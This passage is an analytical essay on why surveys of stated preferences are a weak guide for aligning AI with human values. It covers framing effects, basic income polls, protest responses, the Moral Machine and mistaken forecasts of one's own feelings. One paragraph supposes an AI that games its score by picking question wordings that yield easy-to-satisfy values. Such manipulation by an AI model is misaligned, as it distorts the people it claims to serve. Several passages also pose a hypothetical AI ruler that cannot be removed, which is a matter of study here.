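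But the figures would look much the same if people hadn't thought about safeguards until they read a sentence about them. Being told that a company has no safeguards is also alarming in itself, because people seldom mention that a precaution is missing unless it ought to be there. Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask people what they had assumed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, answers to the shortest version are a poor guide to what people think of an AI project whose safeguards are unknown. A survey of futures that leaves out who is in control, or what happens to people who object, may get similarly hopeful answers.

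Some changes in wording don't matter. Dreksler and colleagues also asked when an AI with subjective experience would exist. Some respondents gave the probability that one would exist by a certain year, and others gave the year by which it would have a certain probability. After converting both kinds of answer to the same form, the researchers found no significant difference. In leogao's polls, people were equally unenthusiastic about a cheap and painless way to change one's appearance, whether or not the question mentioned looking like a celebrity. But nobody can reliably tell beforehand which changes will matter. For example, the magic version of the robot question was supposed to make the idea more attractive.

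### A basic income with and without its taxes

Cost is the most important omission in surveys about policy, and a set of Finnish polls happened to measure its effect. Between 2015 and 2017, while Finland planned and then began a trial of basic income, several organisations asked Finns whether they liked the idea. Ville-Veikko Pulkka, a University of Helsinki researcher who had worked on the trial's design with Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, collected the results, which range from 29 to 79 percent in favour.

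| Survey | How it described a basic income | Support |
|---|---|---|
| e2, the Centre Party's think tank, 2015 | A benefit that automatically encourages work and enterprise | 79% |
| Kela, 2015, general question | A benefit guaranteed automatically to everyone | 69% |
| European Social Survey, published in 2017 | A more exact definition, stressing that there are no conditions | 59% |
| Pulkka and Heikki Hiilamo, 2017 | €560 a month, with housing allowance and earnings-related benefits kept | 51% |
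| EVA, a business policy forum, 2017 | A payment at the level of minimum income that would require higher income tax | 39% |
| Kela, 2015, detailed questions | Various amounts, each with a flat rate of tax | 29–35% |

The top figure and the one from EVA are easy to discount because each description contains an argument. Most people would like a benefit that is sure to encourage work, and few like higher taxes. The two Kela results are more informative because they come from the same survey. Support fell by about half when the question included a tax rate alongside the payment. Social Justice Ireland (2021) also reports this drop, as an example of what goes wrong when people discuss basic income in general terms.

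When Kela asked general questions about basic income in 2002 and 2015, the answers were very positive. But according to *From idea to experiment* (Kangas 2016), Kela's report on the planned trial, small differences between models of basic income may lead to very different outcomes, so discussing the idea in general is of little help in designing a trial. A person who says yes to "basic income" might mean a full one, which replaces much of the existing welfare system, or a partial one, which leaves most earnings-related benefits alone.

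Pulkka doubts that 29 to 35 percent is the true level of support, even though those respondents knew the tax rate. He thinks most people don't realise that a high flat tax may leave them paying about the same as before once they count the basic income. Suppose the state pays everyone €560 a month and taxes all earnings at 40 percent. A woman who earns €2,500 pays €1,000 in tax and gets €560 back, so her net tax is €440, or less than 18 percent of her earnings. If she compares the 40 percent with her present tax rate and forgets the €560, she will think the scheme costs her far more than it does. Finns are also used to tax rates that rise with income, and some may have rejected the flat rate on principle while liking the basic income.

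Pulkka and Hiilamo therefore gave the amount and left out the taxes. Fifty-one percent thought €560 a month was a good idea and 21 percent thought it a bad one. Support was lower for a larger payment (33 percent) and lower still for a smaller one (27 percent). The government was already testing €560, which may have made it seem the sensible choice. Participation income, an alternative that requires unemployed people to study, volunteer or do something else useful of their own choosing, had 78 percent support.

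If the question leaves out the taxes, respondents have to guess who pays and can imagine that the scheme is free. Giving only the tax rate makes the scheme look more expensive than it is, so there may be no neutral wording. A researcher could show each household its own gain or loss, which would be fairer than either, but this requires a detailed model of Finnish taxes and benefits.

Nobody has such a model for imagined futures. The Collective Intelligence Project's question, which asked people to choose between a society of guaranteed jobs and one of guaranteed incomes, was closer to Kela's general question than to its detailed ones. Both societies would have costs, and people might find one set much harder to accept than the other. The researcher can leave the costs out and let respondents imagine them, or can make up figures for an economy that doesn't exist. Either way, the answers partly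 reflect imagined or invented costs rather than the future in question.

### Whether there is a preference to find

Finns may not have settled opinions about basic income, in which case no wording of the question is the right one. Better technique would solve the problem only if they do have settled opinions, which a careful enough researcher should be able to bring out.

The evidence for that possibility begins with gambling experiments from the early 1970s, in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout. One bet might give a very good chance of winning $4, and the other a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the bet they appeared to prefer depended on whether they were asked to choose or to name a price. People seem to think mainly about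 the size of the prize when they name a price, and more about the chance of winning when they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

In 2006 Lichtenstein and Slovic collected this work and much that followed it in *The Construction of Preference*. On this view, people often construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind.

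People can construct an answer on the spot without it being arbitrary. A woman who has never thought about living forever may think of her grandchildren, then of being bored, and say yes because the grandchildren matter more. Her answer is new, but she based it on things she cares about. Hausman goes further, arguing that people invent their answers to contingent valuation surveys and that the data are therefore useless for serious analysis. His conclusion holds only if the considerations people draw on, or the way they combine them, have little to do with what they value.

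Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec came closest to showing this in 2003. They presented business students with ordinary goods, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would buy each item for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew they might really have to buy. Students with high numbers offered much more than those with low ones. For the keyboard, the fifth with the highest numbers offered an average of $56, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

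Yet the answers looked orderly. Nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. They asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but all their prices were higher or lower depending on the first figure they had considered. The three economists called this "coherent arbitrariness". It weakens the NOAA panel's hope that internal consistency would at least give some reason to believe an answer, because these people were consistent about an amount that a random number had helped to set.

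In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and got a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. So the keyboard result probably exaggerates how easily a random number can change what people will pay. The weaker point, that people are better at comparing similar things than at putting a figure on any of them, is consistent with what market researchers told the NOAA panel.

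The economist Charles Plott has defended the opposite view, that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments designed to discredit the work on reversed bets, but they found the reversals anyway. In 1996 Plott argued that people make such mistakes at first, when they act on impulse in a situation they don't understand. In his view, their choices become more consistent when they make the same kind of choice repeatedly, with real rewards and a chance to see the results. James Cox and Grether published supporting evidence the same year. In a market with real money, most of the systematic reversals disappeared after a few rounds.

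Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, by contrast, found that when groups of people bid against each other to listen to the noise, the bids within each group drew together over the rounds, but the groups didn't converge on a common price. Groups that started with a high figure stayed high. Practice had made people agree with their group, which is different from finding out what the noise was worth to them.

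This suggests a way to tell the two views apart. If practice uncovers an existing preference, people who practise in different ways should end up with about the same preference. If practice creates the preference, they may end up with different ones and be fully settled in them. The evidence so far is mixed, and it comes from studies involving bets, noises and keyboards.

Both views give reason to doubt a person's first answer to a survey about an imagined future. If preferences are constructed, her answer to a question about a world without work reflects the wording as well as the person. If they are discovered, she hasn't had the practice she needs to discover hers. Plott's view gives more reason for hope only where people can try something repeatedly and see what happens, which nobody can do with the future of a whole civilisation.

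### Building values out of short answers

Some AI alignment researchers have accepted that human values are partly unformed and tried to work with them anyway. The most detailed attempt is Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function, a single score that an AI could maximise. Armstrong assumes that people's values are contradictory, incomplete and easy to manipulate. Observing people's behaviour isn't enough to work out what those values are. In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a rule favouring simple explanations can't exclude the absurd theory that people act to frustrate their own preferences, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recounts.

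Armstrong starts with the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as thinking that a party would have been better without a certain guest. If someone has never made a comparison the AI needs, the AI describes a brief hypothetical situation and takes her reaction as evidence of her values. The description has to be brief because a long chain of arguments could talk her into almost anything. The AI then puts these comparisons and reactions on a common scale and combines them. When they conflict, it gives weight to what she thinks about her own preferences, for instance that she would like to be less jealous. Armstrong aims for a version of her values that is good enough and avoids disasters, and doesn't claim that it would be her true values, since there may be no such thing.

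This is a sensible reply to Hausman, because it doesn't need a settled preference to exist before the question. But leogao's polls are also brief hypotheticals, and they show how much the answers depend on wording. The robot question and the magic question would produce two fragments that disagree about nearly the same future. Armstrong could say that the method is meant for this kind of conflict. Most people would presumably not want their future to depend on the word "magic", and an AI could give weight to that wish. But it would still have to decide which answer to keep, and it would learn about the wish by asking another question in words.

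An AI also poses a risk that pollsters don't. If it writes its own hypotheticals and gets a high score for satisfying the values it finds, it can raise its score by choosing wordings that produce values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong's insistence on brief questions limits how far the AI could lead someone in one step, but the AI could still choose among thousands of brief questions.

### Reasons instead of preferences

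Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same psychology. They cite Lichtenstein and Slovic for the claim that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and conclude that an AI shouldn't treat preferences as basic. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another. Unless an AI knows the reasons behind it, it can't extend the preference to new cases in a way the person would endorse. They also object to storing people's preferences as a list of comparisons between entire histories of the universe, because the list would be enormous and of little help with a choice that isn't on it.

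One proposed model divides a decision into three steps. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as fairness or beauty, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. Applied to the polls on work, this could explain why wording matters so much. The robot question may bring up both leisure and the fear of being useless, while the income question is mostly about money. People may hold the same values throughout but apply different ones to each question.

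The second step can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not think them equally good. A single score can't represent her position. Some of the 24 to 42 percent who took no side in leogao's three polls may have felt similarly, while others presumably didn't care.

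If reasons are what matter, researchers should ask for them, as leogao's polls on endless life did. People said they worried about overpopulation and inequality, but their answers hardly changed when the questions removed both problems, which suggests that these worries weren't the main thing holding them back. The reasons people give may partly be explanations they come up with after answering, and an AI that inferred their values from those reasons would inherit the mistake.

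The larger part of the proposal changes the alignment target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards that suit its social role, as we expect of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. Framing can still affect the result, because negotiators also have to put things into words. But most people have dealt with assistants, doctors and officials, and experience has tested their opinions about how people in those roles should behave. This is much closer to the conditions in which Plott expects people to know what they want. People are therefore better able to say how an AI system should behave in a given role than which future they prefer.

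It also leaves the first question unanswered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this because they have in mind many AI systems with limited roles, not a single powerful system that acts on the preferences of humanity as a whole. Their standards would cover how a medical AI should treat a patient but not whether an AI should bring about a world without work, and they don't need to cover that unless someone gives an AI that job.

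## Protest responses, disbelief and refusal to choose

The fourth premise is that people believe the survey's description and answer the question as posed. Suppose a survey asks people to vote for or against a world in which an AI governs every country. The AI is honest and competent, nearly everyone is healthy and well off, and nobody can vote the AI out.

Suppose a survey describes a well-governed world whose ruler can't be removed, and asks people to vote for or against it. A retired teacher leaves the question blank because she thinks no majority has the right to impose such a ruler on everyone. This is a protest response. She rejects the idea that a vote can decide the matter, so her blank doesn't show how good she thinks life in that world would be. An accountant votes against it because he expects any ruler who can't lose office to go bad. This is scenario rejection, because he has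 judged a badly governed world instead of the one described. A student skips the question because she doesn't mind who governs as long as the buses run, so she is the only one of the three who is indifferent.

Evidence that the AI governs well might persuade the accountant, but it wouldn't answer the teacher's objection. A survey that counts only the votes in favour treats the accountant, the teacher and the student the same way.

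Someone who votes against this world because she values elections more than wealth has answered the question. Analysts who classify her answer as a protest discard a real preference.

### Sorting the zeros

Valuation researchers usually look for protests by asking people who offer nothing, or vote no, to explain why. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents didn't want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. Of these, 37 percent said they couldn't afford it and 32 percent already gave to another cause. The researchers treated both reasons as signs that the person's true value was zero. *Economic valuation of a holistic rewilding approach in multifunctional landscapes*, a survey on rewilding in Germany, used similar follow-up questions for people who always chose to leave things as they were.

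Whether a zero counts as a protest depends heavily on the researcher. The Australian study also recorded a true zero for 20 people who said they already supported bird conservation in other ways, though they evidently care about birds. *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) found broad agreement that objections to taxes or distrust of government are protests, and that being unable to pay is not. Practice varies for other reasons. One study recorded true zeros for people who opposed food additives "in principle". Another classified people as protesters if they doubted that a proposal would work, which mixes disbelief with protest.

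*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) covers 254 samples from 157 studies. Researchers had labelled an average of 18 percent of the answers as protests, and 59 percent in one case, according to *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019).

In Frey and Pirscher's own survey, the protest rate depended heavily on how protest was defined. They asked 1,335 Germans, mostly from a university mailing list, how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farms treated the animals better. Unlike most researchers, they looked at the reasons of people who offered money as well as of people who didn't. The protest rate was 8.7 percent if it included only people who offered nothing and gave a protest reason, but 32.3 percent if it included everyone who gave such a reason. The larger group includes people who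 said that animal welfare is a moral question money can't regulate, and people who wanted the government to deal with it. It also includes people who just needed more information and were not really protesting.

Very few of those who offered to pay nothing said that animal welfare didn't matter to them. In their comments, many participants objected to paying for one improvement at a time but said they would pay a lot for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every respect, an option the survey didn't include.

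### Answering about a different world

As Carson accepts, even a careful survey can't get everyone to believe every detail, so researchers commonly ask people afterwards what they had assumed. A later test of the Exxon Valdez questionnaire, reported in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1998), shows how much these assumptions can matter. In one group of 322 people, 31 thought that without the escort ships there would be a great deal more damage than the interviewer had described. Of these, 25 (81 percent) voted for the ships, compared with 49 percent of the other 291.

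Support for the ships may explain some of that gap, since people who already favoured them had a reason to expect the worst. But most of the 31 seem to have voted on a worse accident than the one the questionnaire described, as the 1993 panel had feared people might.

Researchers can compare people's beliefs about an oil spill with what biologists expect, but nobody has comparable evidence on how an AI would govern after fifty years in power. The accountant who thinks it would go bad may be right, and telling him to assume otherwise may not work. Disbelief may be one reason the extra stipulations in the endless-life poll made so little difference. A survey could ask the accountant how likely he thinks the AI is to keep governing well. If he says 10 percent, his no mostly reflects that forecast, and an AI can learn little from it about whether he would like the world described.

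### What to do with a quarter of the sample

Once analysts have identified the protesters, they can drop them, keep them at zero, or model what they would have said. Suppose researchers ask 100 people to vote on the AI-run world and score it from 0 to 10. Seventy-five take part, voting 45 to 30 in favour and giving it an average score of 6. The other 25 refuse in protest. Analysts use a statistical model to estimate the protesters' answers from those of the voters most like them in age, education and politics. Those voters were 40% in favour and 60% against, with an average score of 5, so the analysts assign the protesters 10 votes in favour, 15 against and a score of 5 each.

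| Treatment of the 25 protesters | In favour | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% | 6.0 |
| Count them as against, with a score of zero | 45% | 4.5 |
| Model their answers | 55% | 5.75 |

If everyone scores some rival world at 5, an AI that maximises the average score will choose the AI-run world under the first and third rules and the rival under the second, even though the public's opinion is the same in each case.

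Dropping protesters is the most common choice. Rankin and Robinson quote the economist Freeman, who defends it by arguing that a person who bids zero because he already has a right to the good isn't reporting what it is worth to him. That is a fair point, but Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that removing protesters biases the sample if they differ from other people. According to Rankin and Robinson, the 1993 panel similarly warned that such exclusions could leave a sample of "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

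In Frey and Pirscher's survey, people would pay an average of €2.89 more for a kilo of pork if the pigs had more space. Leaving out protesters who had offered nothing raised the average modestly, to €3.09. Leaving out unusually high offers made a much bigger difference, lowering the figure to €2.10. The researchers had also excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans at the start, because the survey was about food they don't buy. That makes sense for estimating the price of pork, but a survey of how the public wants farms to treat animals should include them, since some presumably gave up meat over that issue.

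Someone who said that Exxon should pay for the escort ships may have cared a great deal about the Alaskan coast. She objected to paying for them herself, so dropping her answer loses little information about how much people value the coast. But the teacher objects to having a ruler she can't remove, which is the main feature of the AI-run world she was asked about. If analysts drop everyone who refuses to be governed by an AI, they will measure only how the remaining people feel about it, and the results will wrongly suggest that people consent.

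A model doesn't solve this, because it fills in the teacher's answer from people who resemble her in other ways but were willing to vote. Some protesters may also object to an AI using their answers at all, and modelling those answers is one such use.

Counting refusals as zero keeps them in the total but still lets other people's gains outweigh them. If the 75 voters had scored the AI-run world at 7 instead of 6, the average would have been 5.25 even with every protester at zero, and the AI would again have chosen it over the rival. A little more prosperity for the majority would have outweighed the objections of a quarter of the public, who had refused to treat self-government as something to trade.

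For this kind of protest, it is better to report the refusals separately, with the reasons, and let people decide what to do about them. Refusals also fit more naturally into a constraint on what an AI may do than into a score. Not every refusal should be a veto, though. Some people will skip a question because they find it silly, and dropping them does little harm.

### Values people won't trade

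Psychologists have studied refusals like the teacher's under the name "sacred values". Philip Tetlock uses the term for values that a community treats as infinitely important, so that it considers it wrong even to compare them with ordinary goods. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues discuss these alongside Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's similar concept of protected values, which people resist trading off, especially for money.

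In experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people reacted to proposals that put a price on sacred values with moral outrage and "cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm the value. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes people becoming less flexible when offered money to give up a sacred value. A survey that asks the teacher how much richer the AI-run world would have to be before she accepted it may therefore make her more opposed to it.

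People who refuse to trade aren't necessarily confused, either. Two experiments in Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* suggest that sacred values can make a decision easier, even when it remains upsetting. The teacher may have known her answer at once and still found the question unpleasant.

An AI that maximises expected scores can't take "infinitely important" literally. If losing self-government were infinitely bad, the AI would have to reject any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it. If every action carried some such chance, the AI couldn't rank them. But any finite number it used instead would imply that some amount of other benefits could make up for the loss, and the teacher refused to name such an amount.

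People who refuse a trade in a survey may be less absolute than they sound. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most research on sacred values involved low stakes. They argue that people have to defer less to these values as the stakes rise, because nobody can fund every cause without limit. A voter might insist that no sum of money is worth a child's life, then oppose the tax that would pay for safer crossings. Refusing a trade in a survey has no real consequences, so hypothetical bias can affect refusals as well as offers to pay.

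Tetlock's work also includes a way to test how firm a refusal is. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, Tetlock asked opponents of markets in organs and in babies for adoption whether they would still object if, for example, the poor got vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income, or every other method had failed. Sixty percent remained opposed. Those who dropped their objections seem to have had practical worries, such as the exploitation of the poor, while many of the rest probably objected on principle. Some may not have believed these conditions would hold, so 60 percent is better read as an upper limit on the share who objected on principle.

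A survey about the AI-run world could use the same method by asking people who refuse whether they would still refuse if the AI had already governed well for fifty years, or if elected governments had repeatedly failed to prevent wars. The Blue Rose result alone can't show how many of the people who rejected a world run by superintelligent AI would object to any such world, and how many expected this one to go badly.

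### Whom the car should spare

A survey can also cause problems by leaving people no way to refuse. The largest example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma had two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. By varying the characters, the researchers estimated how much nine factors affected people's choices.

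The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors also tended, less strongly, to spare women, fit people and people of high social status. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues didn't think governments had to follow public opinion on this, but they expected a strong backlash if a car that followed the German rule sacrificed children.

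Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine's format had produced some of the preferences it recorded. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. About half had to say which group a car should kill to save the other, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, while 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

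Both figures may be accurate. A person who thinks a car should ignore sex may still fall back on "women and children first" when she has to pick. The forced choice then records her tie-breaker, which is useful only if the car has to use it. A car doesn't have to, because it can decide by the number of people at risk or by whether it would have to swerve. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9 percent preferred a car that considered only such features of the situation to one that also considered who the people were.

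Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, reasonably objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third offered to "treat the lives" of both groups equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But on half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower than with the gentler wording, and on lawfulness a narrow majority preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

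In their reply, Awad and colleagues also reported new data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after their thirteen dilemmas. Users showed how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status. The status result contradicted their choices in the dilemmas, where they had favoured executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues concluded that people would probably be unhappy to see a car act on that bias. On the age slider, users still favoured the young, whereas about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment.

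The sliders don't settle the disagreement about age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's choices, so anyone who left it there repeated the forced-choice result, although nearly everyone moved at least one. The users had also sought out the website themselves. The results of the two methods agree fairly well that most people don't want cars to consider sex or status, but they don't establish what people want for children.

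Researchers still use the original forced choices as a standard for AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's alignment by how close its nine preferences are to those of the Moral Machine's users. Other things being equal, a model that ignored sex and status would score worse than one that slightly favoured women and the rich. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models reproduce human answers, also offers only the two deadly outcomes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters, with moral weights learned from the same data. This matters little for an experiment on voting rules, but an AI trained to match these answers would learn people's tie-breakers as if they were their first choices.

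### A way to abstain

Letting people abstain is the obvious remedy, but it can make the results harder to interpret. In ordinary opinion polls, offering a "don't know" option often raises the share of people who give that answer by as much as 20 to 25 points. Some of them have no opinion, and others may just want to get to the next question.

The 1993 panel had recommended a "would not vote" option, and Carson, Hanemann and colleagues tested it on the Exxon Valdez questionnaire. Interviewers gave 300 people the original version and 322 people one that added the words "or would you not vote". The researchers had three reasons to expect support to fall. Supporters and opponents might abstain in equal numbers, indifferent people might abstain instead of dividing between for and against, or people who had been too embarrassed to oppose a good cause might abstain instead of supporting it.

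Support hardly changed, at 53 percent in the original version and 52 percent in the new one. The share who were unsure or wouldn't vote rose from 7 to 18 percent, while opposition fell from 41 to 30 percent. Nearly all the extra abstainers seem to have been people who would otherwise have voted no. Carson and colleagues suggest that those in favour were sure of their answer because the interview had told them so much before the vote. A two-sentence question about the far future gives people much less information on which to base a firm answer.

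The estimates still depended on how analysts treated the abstainers. When they counted abstentions as votes against, the conservative estimate of average willingness to pay was $54.01, close to the $52.81 from the original version. When they dropped everyone who was unsure or abstained, it rose by nearly a quarter, to $66.97. The samples were too small to rule out that the option had an effect at individual prices, but the overall pattern is a good argument for offering it and for keeping the people who use it in the analysis.

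For questions about AI, the right option depends on the objection. "Treat them equally" suits someone who rejects a distinction, "neither" suits someone who rejects both worlds, and "I would not vote" suits the teacher, who rejects the vote. The survey should ask people why they chose one of these options, and it should describe the consequences as plainly as it does for the other options. Otherwise people may choose one because it sounds kinder, as some of Bigman and Gray's respondents probably did.

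The consequences of answering "neither" are the hardest to spell out. In the Exxon Valdez survey, Prince William Sound would have had no escort ships unless the programme was approved, so counting abstainers as opponents had a clear meaning. Refusing to choose between an AI-run world and today's elected governments also has a clear result, because the governments stay. But if both options are worlds transformed by AI, the researcher has to specify what third world people who refuse both would live in.

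## Judging a life one has not lived

The fifth premise, that people can judge a life they have not lived, can fail even if they would choose exactly as they say. A woman might choose a world of guaranteed incomes now but not value it once she was living in it. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, distinguish decision utility, the value that a person's choices imply, from experience utility, how good or bad her life feels as she lives it. An AI that follows a survey relies on decision utility. It will also deliver experience utility only if people are good at predicting their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting.

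### Life on dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed often need hemodialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared 49 hemodialysis patients in Michigan with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that beeped at random times, usually once every 90 minutes, and asked them to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, both groups estimated their mood in a typical week and in lives they had to imagine.

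| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The dialysis patients were in nearly as good a mood as the healthy people, and the small difference could be due to chance. But the healthy people expected to feel bad more than good if they were on dialysis. They made this mistake even though most of them were asked to imagine at least a year of dialysis, which should have reminded them that people get used to things.

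The patients made a mistake in the other direction. They thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill, estimating an average of 1.16, but healthy people averaged only 0.83. Most of the patients had presumably been healthy once, so having lived both lives didn't enable them to compare the two accurately. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the joy of recovering, which would fade, instead of the ordinary life of someone who had never been ill. Similarly, a person who is asked about a world without work could picture the day her job disappears instead of an ordinary day ten years later.

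Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported a similar average mood on a short questionnaire. Patients might also call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because other studies found the same gap with scales that leave less room for such differences in interpretation. A more important limitation is that people care about more than their mood. A patient can be cheerful and still regret the journeys and the work she has had to give up because of her illness.

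### How large the errors are

Psychologists have found similar errors in people's predictions about elections, football matches and the end of relationships. People usually overestimate how much such events will affect their happiness, a tendency called the impact bias. This is partly because they forget how much else will be on their minds and underestimate how quickly they will adapt.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual method exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing, and to predict how happy they will be in general some days later. When the day comes, the researchers ask them how happy they are without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues think many people take the first question to be about how they will feel when thinking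 about the result, so they seem to have predicted badly when they answered a different question.

In the team's experiments, most participants did misread the question in this way, and clearer wording reduced the overestimate. The team also pooled 84 studies to see whether the error depended on what researchers asked and when. They measured the gap between predicted and actual feelings in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, in which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average overestimate was 0.55. It rose to 0.80 when researchers asked how people felt in general after a delay, and was practically zero (−0.01) when they asked how people felt about the event itself immediately afterwards.

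Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and combined conditions meant to have opposite effects. They also thought Levine and colleagues had miscoded some results. With their corrections, the −0.01 became 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In a further reply, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of these corrections and reported a new experiment about a newspaper article on a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the article and answered immediately averaged 4.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read it and then watched a neutral video for two minutes before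 answering averaged 2.93.

Two minutes of distraction thus made more difference than anything in the dispute over coding. The two sides disagree about how well people predict what they will feel when thinking about an event, but agree that people overestimate its effect on their general happiness later. General happiness is the more relevant measure for a world people would live in for decades. Clearer questions reduce this error, so a survey about futures could ask people how they would feel on an ordinary day when their minds were on something else.

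As with hypothetical bias, an error that was the same for every future would not change their ranking, but people adapt to some circumstances more than others. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews how people respond to noise, imprisonment, disability and growing wealth, and discusses what helps or hinders adaptation. A respondent may therefore rank a rich but noisy world too high, because she would soon take the money for granted while the noise went on annoying her.

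### Work without need

Lottery winners come closer than most people to living in a world where nobody needs a job. The General Social Survey (GSS) has long asked working Americans whether they would go on working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives (the *richwork* question). In 2024, 872 said they would continue and 461 said they would stop, so about 35 percent of those who chose would stop. The Washington Times (2013) reported a Gallup poll in which 31 percent of workers said they would stop after winning $10 million, down from between 39 and 44 percent in earlier polls.

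Fewer lottery winners actually stop working. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed winners in Ohio and Iowa. Of the 117 in the final sample, 14.5 percent had quit, and 63 percent were still working full time for the same employer. In *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, Furaker and Hedenus (2009) found that fewer than 12 percent of winners in a 2005 Swedish survey had quit.

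The prizes were often too small to live on, so the winners who kept working are weak evidence that people underestimate how much they like their jobs. In the American sample, prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million. The average was $3.63 million overall and $2.59 million among those who kept working, which implies that the 17 who quit had won nearly $10 million each on average. The poll about a $10 million prize may therefore be less wrong than it looks. Only 16 percent of the winners contacted replied, and earlier surveys disagree with each other. Arvey and colleagues cite one from 1978 in which nearly 80 percent of people who won $1 million quit, and another from 1985 in which 11 percent of winners did.

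Tax records include lottery winners who would not answer a survey. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, uses Swedish registers to compare lottery players who had the same chance of winning. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, lowered a winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 percent of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, by Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), reports that an extra $100,000 lowers a household's earnings by about $2,300 a year. The figure is $1,300 in the poorest quarter of households and $3,100 in the richest.

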